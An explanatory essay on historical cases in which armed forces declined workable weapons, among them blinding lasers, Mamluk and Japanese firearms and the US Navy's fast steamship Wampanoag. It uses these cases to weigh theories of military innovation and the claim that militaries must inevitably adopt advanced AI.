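# Weapons that armed forces could have had and declined for their own reasons

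## What it means for a military to decline a weapon

Armed forces prepare to fight each other, so most writers on war expect them to adopt any weapon that gives them an advantage. In neorealism, the school of international relations that explains states' behavior by their need to survive among rivals, this expectation becomes a rule that a few pioneers find better ways of fighting and everyone else copies them. In its survey of the research, E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* reports that the leading competitors' main weapons do tend to become similar.

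Some armed forces have turned down weapons that worked, although no treaty forbade them. The US Navy, for instance, sent attack drones into combat in 1944 and then gave them up. Such refusals came from the forces' own doctrine, their distrust of new machinery, their officers' ideas about the profession, and quarrels over money. They are part of the evidence on whether militaries will inevitably adopt advanced artificial intelligence. Many people hold that armed forces will build and use it whatever anyone decides, because no military forgoes an advantage that its rivals might take.

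### Three tests

A declined weapon is a weapon or automated function that an armed force knew of and could have fielded, but refused, shelved, left unused or withdrew. This includes a design that a ministry rejects on paper and a ship that a navy builds and then lays up. Automated functions count because a force can buy a machine but forbid its crews to use the automatic mode.

A weapon must pass three tests to count as declined, which keeps the category from including every abandoned sketch. First, it must have been feasible, meaning that it worked in trials or combat, or that someone elsewhere had built it with the technology of the day. A combat record is the strongest evidence of feasibility. A trial against an easy target in fine weather is much weaker evidence, and a foreign example shows only that the weapon could be built, not whether this particular force had the workshops to build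 it.

People with the authority to order the weapon must also have known about it. If an inventor's letter sat unread in an ordnance office, the military did not decline the weapon.

A weapon also does not count as declined if a treaty decided the matter. It can still count if the treaty came years after the service had lost interest, because the treaty then only confirmed a choice the service had already made.

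Blinding lasers fail the treaty test, though they easily pass the other two. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for a ban, followed the treaty negotiations from inside. Her paper *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) describes two models that were about to be manufactured and sold in 1995. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" with a leaflet that advertised its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to jam enemy optics, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

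A conference in Vienna adopted the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) on 13 October 1995. It prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions, and transferring them to anyone. It came into force on 30 July 1998, according to the United Nations record. Doswald-Beck calls it the first time since 1868, when governments renounced small exploding bullets, that a weapon was banned before it was used in battle.

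In January the United States was the only delegation to oppose a protocol at all. The campaign group Human Rights Watch published a critical report in May, and 51 senators and members of Congress sent a letter in July. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, issued a new policy, which senior officials described to Human Rights Watch as a major change. The Pentagon ordered the Army to stop its laser programme on 5 October, eight days before the Vienna conference adopted anything. At a briefing, the Pentagon tied the cancellation to the Vienna talks, where it wanted to take a leading part.

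But The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported a second explanation from the Pentagon's spokesman: the weapon had little real value, and its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. The Army had already spent $23 million on it. US Special Operations Command had turned down a similar laser, the Dazer, before Perry's announcement. Its spokesman told The Roanoke Times that the decision was not a direct result of the new policy and that he did not know the reason.

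This case may well include an internal refusal. It still belongs outside the category, because the campaign and the negotiations put so much pressure on the Pentagon that nobody can say what it would have done without them.

### Four internal reasons, and a duller one

An internal reason for declining a weapon is one that arises within the armed force or its ministry, rather than from a treaty or foreign pressure. Four kinds of internal reason come up repeatedly.

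Doctrine is an armed force's settled teaching on how it fights and what its weapons are for. Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, summarises the political scientist Barry Posen's argument for why forces hold on to it so hard. They exist to destroy another organisation that is trying to destroy them, but they rarely get realistic practice, and doctrine makes that uncertainty bearable. Adopting a weapon that does not fit the doctrine therefore unsettles something the force relies on, as well as costing money. In the Second World War, General Lesley McNair, who headed the US Army's ground forces at home, resisted a heavy tank because doctrine gave the job of killing enemy tanks to light, fast tank destroyers.

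A military may decline a weapon because it doubts the weapon will work when soldiers depend on it. James Ripley, who ran the Union Army's ordnance department in the American Civil War, held back repeating rifles partly because nobody had shown that their magazine springs and cartridges would stand long use in the field. Such doubts can also lead a military to neglect a weapon, which keeps it unreliable. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, the US Navy gave torpedoes the lowest priority after the First World War and entered the Second with models "barely less erratic than their World War I forefathers".

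Professional culture is what officers respect and what they joined to do. The standard example is the ballistic missile. Grant (2020) reports in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* that the analyst Carl Builder blamed pilot culture for the US Air Force's slow interest in intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, when the Soviet threat was clear and growing.

Bureaucratic politics means contests over budgets and missions between services (the branches of the armed forces, each with its own money and careers) or between offices within them. According to the Hoover essay, by the 1980s the US Army had ceded long-range missiles to the Air Force, which wanted the mission but had little use for conventional missiles. The Navy saw them as a threat to its carrier aircraft, so no service took responsibility for a weapon that all three could have used.

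In practice these reasons overlap, and the documents make them hard to separate. A pilot who dislikes missiles will argue that they are unreliable, and the file will usually record only that argument.

A force may also decline a weapon because it correctly concludes that the weapon costs too much or does too little. This should be the starting assumption. Grant, a US Air Force officer who examined ten American drone programmes, found that adoption and rejection depended mostly on usefulness and steady funding, while culture strengthened or weakened the result.

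A sensible refusal still counts as declining a weapon, but it bears much less on the argument about inevitability, since nobody claims that armies adopt weapons that are no use to them. Cases matter more when a force kept refusing after its practical reason had gone, because the price had fallen, a war had exposed the need, or a similar force had bought the weapon and done well with it. Even these cases are hard to separate from sensible refusals, because usefulness depends on what a force plans to do. Given what McNair believed tanks were for, a heavy tank really was of little use to him.

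### Four theories of military innovation

Political scientists have mostly asked why militaries change, and one has to turn their answers round to get an account of refusal.

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) uses France, Britain and Germany between the world wars to compare two theories. Organisation theory treats armed forces as bureaucracies attached to their routines, while balance-of-power theory treats states as responding to threats. Posen argues that soldiers left to themselves carry on as before, and that innovation requires civilian leaders to step in. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that because civilians lack the expertise to write new doctrine, they work through mavericks, officers who already agree that change is necessary. If Posen is right, refusals should be common in quiet years and in services that politicians leave alone, and a frightened government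 should be able to end them.

Fay's account of the 1990s shows how hard the second part can be. General Colin Powell, the senior American officer, proposed to shrink the forces by a quarter while keeping their structure and doctrine. The service chiefs eventually accepted the cut to avoid more fundamental changes, and then stayed united against civilian reformers for over a decade. In Posen's defence, his theory would not predict much civilian urgency at the time, because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and no comparable threat had replaced it.

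Stephen Rosen gives civilians a far smaller part. He holds that military organisations "are designed not to change" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation*), because a bureaucracy exists to perform established tasks in a regular way. He wants to explain major innovation, which he defines as a change in how one of a service's main combat arms fights, or the creation of a new arm. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argues that major innovation in peacetime starts with senior officers who set out a "new theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They then create a promotion path so that younger officers who practise the new way of fighting can rise to command.

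If Rosen is right, a service can decline a weapon without anyone rejecting it. The service buys the weapon but stops promoting the officers who understand it, and twenty years later no senior leader will defend its budget. In each case, it matters whether the weapon has an operational constituency, meaning people in the service, from operators to its chief, whose careers and missions depend on it. A weapon that makes an existing specialty better at its job should need no new promotion path and meet less resistance.

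In *The Masks of War* (1989), Builder described the American services as personalities with five "faces". FPRI's *The Marine Mask of War* (2011) lists these as what a service reveres, how it measures itself, whether it cares more for the "toys" or the "arts" of war, how sharply its branches differ, and how insecure it feels about its own legitimacy. The Navy reveres tradition and independent command at sea, the Air Force technology, and the Army its bond with the citizenry. On this view, a service turns away even useful weapons if they displace the activity at the centre of its identity, so different services would be expected to refuse different weapons.

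The Hoover essay applies Builder's ideas to a century of unmanned weapons and concludes that identity was the best predictor of which ones succeeded. Grant, on a narrower set of aircraft, gives it much less weight. The essay also reports an important exception, which is that the Air Force would adopt machines that went against its culture when it faced a rival for the mission. The rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán recalled how it kept missiles out of the Army's hands: "We used the term 'pilotless aircraft' to cover all types of missiles." Explanations from identity are easy to supply afterwards, since almost any refusal protects somebody's self-image, so they persuade only where the evidence about identity is older than the refusal.

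Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of military innovations without relying on psychology. According to E-International Relations, the theory holds that an innovation's spread depends on financial intensity, which is the investment a state needs to develop and sustain it, and organisational capital, which is the capacity of the state's institutions to rebuild themselves around it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. Nuclear weapons require enormous sums but fairly modest reorganisation, while suicide terrorism requires little money but a great deal of organisational change. Higher requirements slow an innovation's spread and make any given state less likely to try to adopt it. States that hold back may develop a countermeasure, find an ally or stay neutral.

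Refusal should therefore be most common when poor or rigid forces face expensive or disruptive weapons. Horowitz's two quantities do not explain why a rich force would decline a cheap weapon that would have fitted its existing units, so the explanation must come from one of the other three accounts.

All four theories are limited because the main work on military innovation concerns relatively narrow technologies, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power*. A carrier or a missile has only a few uses, unlike electricity or AI.

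### Three claims inside technological determinism

Technological determinism is the family of claims that technology follows its own course and that societies and armies must follow it. People who apply it to weapons tend to conflate three claims, and a declined weapon bears on each differently.

The invention claim is that if something can be invented, somebody will invent it. Declined weapons usually provide little evidence for or against this claim, because somebody had already built them. They are more relevant when a refusal stopped the work before anyone learned how good the weapon could become. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising divergences in the technology of premodern societies, argues that more paths were viable than people now assume.

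The adoption claim is that armed forces will take up whatever is useful. Usefulness must be measured independently of adoption, or the claim becomes true by definition. In the strong version of the claim, every capable force adopts a useful weapon fairly soon, while in the weak version some force eventually does. A single refusal can refute only the strong version. Belief in the claim also affects which programmes survive. The Hoover essay describes determinism as one of two narratives that have dominated American defence thinking for fifty years, and says such narratives saved unmanned programmes that the services might otherwise have cut.

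According to the competition claim, armed forces that decline an effective technology are either defeated by rivals that adopt it or driven to adopt it themselves. This process is called competitive selection. Milner and Solstad make a general case of this kind in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, so stronger competition among states speeds adoption. This is the most serious of the three claims because it allows for any number of individual refusals, provided they do not last. Testing it requires knowing how long a refusal held, how dangerous the force's rivals were in those years, and what happened to the force afterwards.

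Histories of weapons are an awkward source for studying refusals. As *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns, military historians can slip into determinism without saying so, and an author who takes the winning technology for granted tends to portray the people who refused it as fools.

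## Firearms in Mamluk Egypt and Tokugawa Japan

Mamluk Egypt and Tokugawa Japan are standard examples of a military turning down a weapon that worked, but later research has discredited large parts of both stories. The Mamluks were soldiers whom Egypt's rulers bought as slaves north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus and trained for years in Cairo as mounted archers. They became the ruling class themselves and governed Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517. In the usual story, they thought guns beneath them, and the Ottomans, who had no objection to guns, destroyed them. Japan's warriors supposedly gave up the gun for 250 years and came to no harm until the Americans arrived.

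### Ayalon's thesis about the Mamluks

In *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956), the historian David Ayalon traced the Mamluks' attitude to guns back to their place in society. Their rank rested on riding and archery, which took years to learn. A recruit could learn the handgun in about a week, but he had to use it on foot because nobody could reload one in the saddle. A Mamluk who took it up would have given up riding and archery, the skills that set him above everyone else. On Ayalon's account, the Mamluks accepted cannon, which did not affect how they fought on horseback, and left handguns to people of low standing.

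The evidence about who carried guns fits the thesis well. Sultan Qaytbay sent the first known Mamluk handgunners to the front in 1490, during a war with the Ottomans. Many of them were *awlad al-nas*, the free-born sons of Mamluks, who were outside the elite. His son al-Nasir Muhammad had a unit of about 500 Black slaves with guns, which helped him defeat two rebellions in Cairo in 1497. Sultan Qansuh al-Ghawri later raised a "fifth corps" of gunmen from sons of Mamluks, Turkmens and Persians. Ayalon found no high-ranking Mamluk among those who fought with firearms.

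His best evidence is an incident of February 1498, which the chronicler Ibn al-Himsi recorded. The young sultan let Faraj Allah, who commanded the Black gunmen, wear clothes and headgear reserved for the Mamluk elite and marry a white Circassian slave. The Mamluks killed Faraj Allah and 50 of his men, losing two of their own. The sultan's advisers then persuaded him to stop giving guns to Black slaves. The incident illustrates Rosen's argument that a new way of fighting needs a path to high rank, since the established soldiers killed the first gunman the sultan tried to promote. But race and competition for money also fed the quarrel, so it is hard to say how much the gun mattered.

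The Ottoman sultan Selim I beat the Mamluks at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria on 24 August 1516, and al-Ghawri died there. His successor, Tuman Bay, lost a second battle at al-Raydaniyya in January 1517, and the Ottomans hanged him in April. Ayalon attributed the Ottoman victory mainly to firearms.

### The guns the Mamluks had

Robert Irwin's essay *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Sultanate Reconsidered* (2004) is the best-known challenge to Ayalon, and other historians have since built on it. The Mamluks may have used their first cannon in 1342, at the siege of Karak, and cannon were common in their army by the later fourteenth century. In *Black Camels and Blazing Bolts*, Chevedden (2004) even calls them pioneers of gunpowder artillery, although their main heavy weapon remained the trebuchet, a siege engine that threw missiles with a long pivoting beam. The Mamluks adopted handguns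 late, but they first faced large numbers of them only in the Ottoman war that began in 1485, and they had their own gunmen in the field by 1490.

Al-Ghawri, who reigned from 1501 to 1516, spent years trying to get more artillery. His envoy spent ten months in Venice in 1506 and 1507 and secured a promise of artillery, which the Venetians did not keep. From 1507 al-Ghawri received wood and copper from the Ottomans, who conquered Egypt in 1517. In 1509 an official sent him stones from Aqaba that supposedly contained copper, but when he had them smelted, they yielded almost none. When a man reported saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, near Karak in 1511, al-Ghawri gave him ten dinars and ordered much more of it. In February 1516 he ordered 200 cannon to Alexandria to protect the port, and according to the Venetian consul there, his army took another 25 or 30 to Syria that summer.

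This evidence is hard to reconcile with a ruler who despised firearms. Irwin's explanation is mostly about materials. Timber, iron, copper and powder ingredients lay largely north of the Mediterranean, much of them in the Ottoman Empire, so the Mamluks had to import guns or the means to make them, often from people hostile to them. Horowitz would call this a problem of financial intensity rather than attitude.

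Ayalon's critics also have a good answer to his point about who carried the guns. No cavalry fought with handguns on horseback in the early sixteenth century. A trained archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a gunman managed one shot at most, though the shot went through armour better. Taking an expensive horseman off his horse to do a job that a recruit could learn in a week would have wasted him. The Ottoman cavalry also kept bows, lances and swords, and left guns to the Janissaries, an infantry corps that the sultan filled with boys taken from Christian households. Since the Ottomans won, leaving guns to the infantry cannot by itself explain the Mamluk defeat, even if it shows aristocratic contempt.

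*Mounted Archery and Firearms* also objects that Ayalon based his case on technology without examining either the bow or the gun, and so never asked whether Mamluk archery was inferior. The earlier war gives some reason to doubt that it was, since the Mamluks beat Ottoman armies in 1486 and again in 1488, before they are known to have had any handguns.

By 1516 the Mamluks faced a different problem, an Ottoman army that fought from a mobile fort. The Ottomans chained carts together, put cannon on them and stationed gunmen behind them, where enemy cavalry could not reach the gunmen during the slow reloading. Czech rebels had invented the formation in the 1420s. The Hungarians adopted it and nearly beat the Ottomans with it in 1443 and 1444, and the Ottomans soon copied it. A modern estimate gives them 10,000 infantry behind 300 carts at Marj Dabiq. The number of carts may be too high, since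 the chronicler Ibn Tulun, who watched the army enter Damascus that autumn, counted thirty wagons and twenty "fortresses on wheels". The Mamluks had nothing like it at Marj Dabiq. Tuman Bay ordered a hundred gun carts for the next battle, five months later, but the Mamluks lost that one too.

The Mamluk army had also shrunk. One historian estimates that its elite cavalry fell from 12,000 in the fourteenth century to between 4,000 and 6,000 in the fifteenth, after plague and economic decline. The Cairo chronicler Ibn Iyas still thought each Mamluk horseman was worth at least a thousand Ottoman foot soldiers.

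Crow (2009), in *Introduction of firearms to the land of Aladdin*, describes Persia's Safavid rulers as far more reluctant than the Ottomans to adopt firearms, much like the Mamluks. The Safavids lost to the same wagon fort at Chaldiran in August 1514. Unlike the Mamluks, however, they could retreat to the Iranian plateau and burn the land behind them, which gave them time to copy the carts. In 1528 they used their own version to beat the Uzbeks.

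Ayalon was right that the Mamluk elite did not fight with handguns and that some of its members once killed men who did. His larger claim, that this attitude kept the state from arming itself and so brought it down, does not hold up well. The sultans never declined the handgun, though a faction briefly obstructed it. The governor of Damascus was training another unit of Black gunmen by August 1498, and al-Ghawri sent 500 to Arabia in 1503. The Mamluks might have raised more infantry if the horsemen had welcomed it, but metal was so scarce that they probably could not have equipped very many.

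### Perrin's account of Japan

Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, made the Japanese case famous with his short book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back*, a review by Watt (1979), summarises his account. In 1543 Portuguese sailors landed with the first firearms the Japanese had seen, and a nobleman bought two of them. These were matchlocks, which a smouldering cord sets off. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and its smiths were soon making excellent copies. In 1575 one side brought 10,000 gunmen to a single battle, and about twenty years later the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that by then the Japanese probably had more and better guns than any European nation and used them more skilfully. From 1603 they began to give up these weapons.

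The first half of this account needs only small corrections. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, notes that simpler handguns had reached Japan before the Portuguese did. He also thinks that the warlord Oda Nobunaga, the victor of 1575, probably had fewer guns than in the legend, and that his men could not have practised firing in rotating ranks, because some of their officers took command only days before the battle. But Japan did adopt guns quickly, and gun units made up about 30 percent of its forces by the Korean war of the 1590s.

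Perrin attributed Japan's turn away from guns largely to the feelings of the samurai, the hereditary warriors. There were a great many of them, they had spent their lives mastering the sword, and a farmer with a matchlock could kill the best of them from a distance. An essay published by the Nippon Foundation lists three other reasons he gave: a wish to restore the ethics that guns had undermined, a reputation abroad that made invasion unlikely, and contempt for a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. The essay is sympathetic to Perrin but doubts that ethics or taste alone could decide how a country arms itself.

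Perrin was really writing about nuclear weapons. He admitted, in a passage that the magazine Rain quoted, that Japan was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear dilemma, but he thought it proved that people can control technology. Watt was unconvinced even then, because the events took place during a long peace in a feudal country closed to the world. The example is still used, and Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, includes it in his list of cases of technological restraint.

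### How the shogunate squeezed the gun trade

Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil war's decisive battle in 1600 and became shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1603. He governed through regional lords, each with his own domain and army, and many of them had fought against him. He worried about how many guns other people owned, though he did not object to guns themselves and was known as a fine shot.

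In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, a gunsmithing centre, the only place allowed to make guns and powder. It forbade the smiths there to work in other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to Edo, now Tokyo, before selling a gun. A commissioner enforced these rules and approved few orders except the shogun's own. The shogunate also paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would not be tempted to work illegally. By 1632 it had put similar officials in charge of powder and ammunition. As orders declined, guns became more expensive and many smiths turned to making swords or tools.

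The figures usually cited to illustrate the decline are reported inconsistently. Perrin says the shogunate's standing order in the seventeenth century was 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. Galindo García gives the same two numbers as Nagahama's total output between 1625 and 1673. Either would be tiny for a country with about a million potential owners in its warrior class. But guns were also made outside Nagahama, and Japanese gunmaking peaked half a century after it had supposedly begun to disappear. The smiths of Sakai, near Osaka, made some 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Their output fell to 500 or fewer around 1700.

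Ieyasu destroyed his last rivals at Osaka in 1615, and after the shogunate put down a large peasant rising at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no serious civil conflict for over two hundred years. The government also closed off foreign supplies by expelling the Spanish in 1624 and the Portuguese in 1639, and confining the Dutch to an artificial island at Nagasaki. From 1635 it required the lords to spend alternate years in Edo with a costly retinue and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, which left them little money for an arms race. Guards on the roads into the city searched travellers for guns.

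Historians disagree about which of these changes caused guns to decline in Japan. The blogger lupusyonderboy quotes several of them in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Conrad Totman, reviewing Perrin's book, wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended". In his view, they had become an expensive and clumsy deterrent once the samurai had stopped fighting each other and the public could not resist the samurai. Peter Lorge agrees that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Alexander Astroth argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking to keep guns from the lords.

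The evidence from Sakai and Nagahama supports Astroth more than one might expect. According to Galindo García, production fell most steeply after two rounds of regulation, one that began near Edo in 1657 and another that went nationwide in the 1680s. Farmers still wanted guns and bought them illegally, so a lack of demand cannot fully explain the decline. Totman's explanation may be enough for guns of war, though. The lords had no one to fight, and the controls made it harder for any of them to start fighting.

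### Guns in villages and arsenals

Japan did not ban guns for 250 years, and Perrin did not claim that it had. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that in his account the country effectively abolished guns without ever officially banning them. But he was wrong that Japan became almost entirely gun-free after 1637. Enomoto's "Giving Up the Gun?" (2018) gathers the evidence against him that Japanese historians have published since the 1980s. Most of it is in Japanese, so the people who cite Perrin have not read it.

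Accounts of Japan's supposed gun ban often start with the "sword hunt" of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. The order listed firearms, but officials mostly collected blades because its main purpose was to distinguish warriors from everyone else. A list from Kaga province records 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns.

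Under the Tokugawa, villagers often had more guns than the warriors. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687 they had over 1,000, while the domain's samurai had 200. The lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 guns in villages in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Karatsu, where villagers had joined the rising of 1637 and 1638, the lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels. The shogunate then dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor gave the guns back in 1639.

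Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, explains why village guns alarmed the authorities so little. For most of the period, people thought of them as farm tools for scaring or killing the boar and deer that ate the crops. A farmer needed a licence, and the village kept track of who had what. When officials prepared to inspect the village of Sanbagawa in 1839, its headmen found a hundred guns. Howell cites an estimate of some 200,000 guns in the whole country, but it is based on the number of samurai, so the real figure could be far higher.

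People largely gave up shooting each other. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers that neither would fire on the other. Protesters brought guns to uprisings but used them to signal. This arrangement weakened from the 1840s, when fear of armed gangs and masterless samurai led villagers to treat their guns as weapons again.

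Japan's warriors also kept their guns. Marksmanship became a respectable martial art, and eight schools produced 72 scrolls on it between 1608 and 1621. Lauro (2012) found in *Displaying Authority* that guns continued to fill the shogun's arsenals and that lords displayed them in processions, at weddings and at funerals. The shogunate required some lords to keep guns. In 1633, for example, the small Mibu domain had to store 80 for the shogun's use in case of war. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunsmithing in Kunitomo, a gunmaking town near Nagahama, and then set up a hidden gun works, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT).

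Perrin's story is partly right, in that Japan did go from leading the world in military firearms to making few and improving them very little. The Japanese had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which strikes its own spark and needs no burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721. But flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities, and the army of the 1840s still had matchlocks.

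The flintlock is therefore the better candidate for a weapon that Japan declined. Europeans had built it, a shogun had held one, and no treaty prevented Japan from adopting it. Samurai pride explains little, since the samurai had already made shooting an art. The refusal looks more like bureaucratic politics, with the lords in the place of rival services. Better guns would have strengthened people whom the shogunate wanted weak. The refusal was also sensible for a long time, because Japan had no enemies and so had little use for a better musket.

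### A refusal under threat and a refusal in peace

The Mamluks faced a powerful neighbour with whom they had already fought a six-year war. They overcame any reluctance about handguns within five years of facing them in large numbers, and they tried to build a wagon fort within five months of seeing one used. Japan did not take up the flintlock for two centuries, during which no foreign army landed. Together, the cases are consistent with the idea that rivalry shortens refusals. They are much weaker evidence that refusing a weapon destroys a state, because the Mamluks lost even though they were adopting guns as fast as they could find the metal.

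The Japanese refusal became dangerous only near its end. By 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai was arguing that Japan could resist foreigners only by adopting their weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shozan judged Edo's coastal defences inadequate. Commodore Matthew Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853. By then the practical reason for refusing had gone, but the shogunate no longer had the money to rearm the country itself, and the gunsmiths had had little work for generations. The shogunate had to let the lords rearm instead, including those it had distrusted since 1600. It fell in 1867. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, describes the fighting during its collapse as Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries. The country kept its independence, and the new government refitted thousands of old matchlocks found in storehouses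 and used them against rebellious samurai.

Isolation, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for how long Japan's refusal lasted. The country's lords were potential rivals, and any who rearmed in secret might have gained an advantage over his neighbours. The shogunate restrained them with hostages, road checks and control of the workshops, but it still missed the gun works at Sendai.

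## The US Navy, the fast steamship and aimed gunfire, 1868 to 1905

After the Civil War ended in 1865, the US Navy, like the Tokugawa shoguns, had no foreign enemy it expected to fight. In 1869 a naval board condemned USS Wampanoag, the fastest steamship in the world, and for the next fourteen years the Navy relied mostly on sailing ships with weak engines. Between 1900 and 1902, Navy officials in Washington rejected continuous-aim firing, a method of keeping a gun pointed at its target while the ship rolled. They called it impossible, although British and some American ships were already using it.

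The historian Elting Morison turned these two episodes into the standard account of a military profession resisting a machine. In his essay on the gunnery dispute, Morison (1950) argued that "military organizations are societies built around and upon the prevailing weapon systems". Officers therefore sense, often correctly, that a new weapon will change how they live and who gets promoted. In a later essay on the Wampanoag, American Heritage's *Inventing a Modern Navy* (2025), he said that most of what anyone knows about the subject still comes from Frank Bennett's *The Steam Navy of the United States* (1896). Bennett was a naval engineer, and the quarrel over the Wampanoag partly set engineers against the officers who commanded ships, so the usual story comes largely from one side.

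### The Wampanoag's trials

In 1863 Confederate raiders built in British shipyards, such as the Alabama, were destroying the Union's merchant ships. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wampanoag I (ScFr)*, the raids seriously endangered peace between the United States and Britain. The Royal Navy was much stronger than the US Navy, so the Americans planned to attack British merchant shipping if war came. They wanted steamers fast enough to catch any ship and escape any pursuer, according to the Command's history of the Ammonoosuc, a sister ship of the Wampanoag.

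Benjamin Isherwood, the Navy's engineer-in-chief, proposed eight such ships. The Wampanoag's hull was 355 feet long and only 45 feet wide, which made it fast under steam but too narrow to carry a large spread of sail. All ocean-going steamers still carried sails, and other offices of the Navy Department protested, but Isherwood won over the navy secretary, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. His engines had two cylinders 100 inches across and ran slowly, so an enormous gear with wooden teeth turned the propeller about twice for each double stroke of the pistons.

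A civilian engineer named Dickerson thought Isherwood's engines wasted steam by letting it into the cylinder for two-thirds of each stroke. He believed that steam behaved like a perfect gas, so that a small amount let in at the start of the stroke would expand and do the rest of the work. His allies in Congress got him a contract for the engines of one of the eight ships, the Idaho. On its trials in 1866 the Idaho never went faster than 8.27 knots, although the contract called for 15. Two other ships with rival engine designs could sustain only about 13 knots.

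The Wampanoag began its speed trial on 11 February 1868, steaming at full speed in rough weather from New Jersey to Georgia. It averaged 16.6 knots over 38 hours and at one point reached 17.75. According to the Naval Institute, its top speed was three knots above the fastest then known at sea. Most American warships of the time made about 11 knots, and British merchant ships averaged about 10. The navy secretary, Gideon Welles, had written in 1865 that the ships built during the war had "only moderate steam power" (Herreshoff Marine Museum, 2021). English engineering journals rejected the Wampanoag's reported speed and suggested that the captain had used his sails in a strong following wind. The Navy had no other ship that fast for 21 years.

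The officers who ran the trial reported that the Wampanoag could easily keep up its best performance across the Atlantic. They thought no seagoing propeller steamer in any country matched it for speed or economy.

### The board of 1869

The Wampanoag served as flagship of the North Atlantic Fleet for about six weeks. The Navy decommissioned it on 5 May 1868, so the ship was already idle when a board under Rear Admiral Goldsborough examined it the following year. The Navy Department had asked the board to judge the wartime ships on power, economy and efficiency, and the board found that the Wampanoag had only power.

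The board complained that the machinery took up too much room and burned too much coal, and that the narrow hull rolled badly and strained. It proposed to rebuild the ship for sailing, with a two-bladed propeller that could sit behind the sternpost under sail in place of the four-bladed one, and a mast in the space taken up by the main gear. It also wanted to remove the four boilers that superheated the steam, because it could see no use for them. The board also wrote that the ship showed "the expediency of consulting, instead of ignoring, experienced naval minds". This remark was plainly aimed at Isherwood, who lost his post in March 1869.

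The Navy Department ordered four of the eight boilers removed to make room for coal, stores and the crew. The ship lay at New York for five years, then became a floating storehouse and barracks at New London, Connecticut, where it rotted until the Navy sold it in 1885.

Steam threatened the skills that had earned sailors and their officers their reputations. Casey, in *America's technological sailor*, argues that it added a mechanical side to the sailor's trade and weakened his traditional relationship with the ship and the ocean. Greim describes how the Navy, as it used sails less, relied less on the petty officers who had learned seamanship in wooden ships. Bennett, in a passage reproduced by the Maritime History of the Great Lakes, was surprised that deck officers had not seized on steam. He wrote that they treated machinery as a "disagreeable necessity" and left it to the engineers.

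The engineers meanwhile gained rank. During the war they got their own bureau, whose chief had the same rank as the commodores who commanded fleets. Such shifts in power are central to William McBride's history of the Navy from 1865 to 1945. According to the summary in *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945* (FitzSimonds, 2002), McBride argues that senior officers generally resist technology that challenges their main type of ship, partly because it would transfer power to people with different skills.

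Navy regulations in the years after the board's report favored sail over steam. One general order required all new ships to have "full sail power". A year later the regulations allowed steam only when "absolutely necessary", and a captain who started his engines had to write his reasons in the log in red ink.

### The practical case against the ship

Most of the board's complaints had some basis, though. Isherwood had wanted iron hulls, but iron was scarce during the war and he had to settle for wood. A long, thin wooden hull flexes easily. His machinery made up as much as 30 percent of the ship's weight and left little room for coal, food or crew. The narrow hull also made the Wampanoag a poor sailing ship, which mattered a great deal once the coal ran out.

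Coal was expensive, and the United States had no coaling stations in the Far East, where its merchant ships most needed protection. The Naval Institute, which otherwise regrets the board's decision, concedes that without more money the Navy had to keep ships that could sail if it wanted them to go far. Sailing ships could also be fast. After the Idaho's failure, the Navy refitted it with sails alone, and it became one of the fastest ships in the fleet.

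The ship's original purpose had also disappeared. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Progressives in Navy Blue and #Interviewing Scott Mobley* describes a navy that policed a maritime empire and turned to national defence only between 1873 and 1898. Mobley, the historian interviewed, rejects the idea that nothing happened in the Navy in those years. A ship with a full set of sails and a small engine was a reasonable choice for patrols on distant stations, and according to Global Maritime History, that was the kind of ship the Navy had. Morison himself wrote that the Wampanoag ended up as a hulk "because no one knew what to do with her in time of peace", an explanation that has more to do with missions than with sailors' pride.

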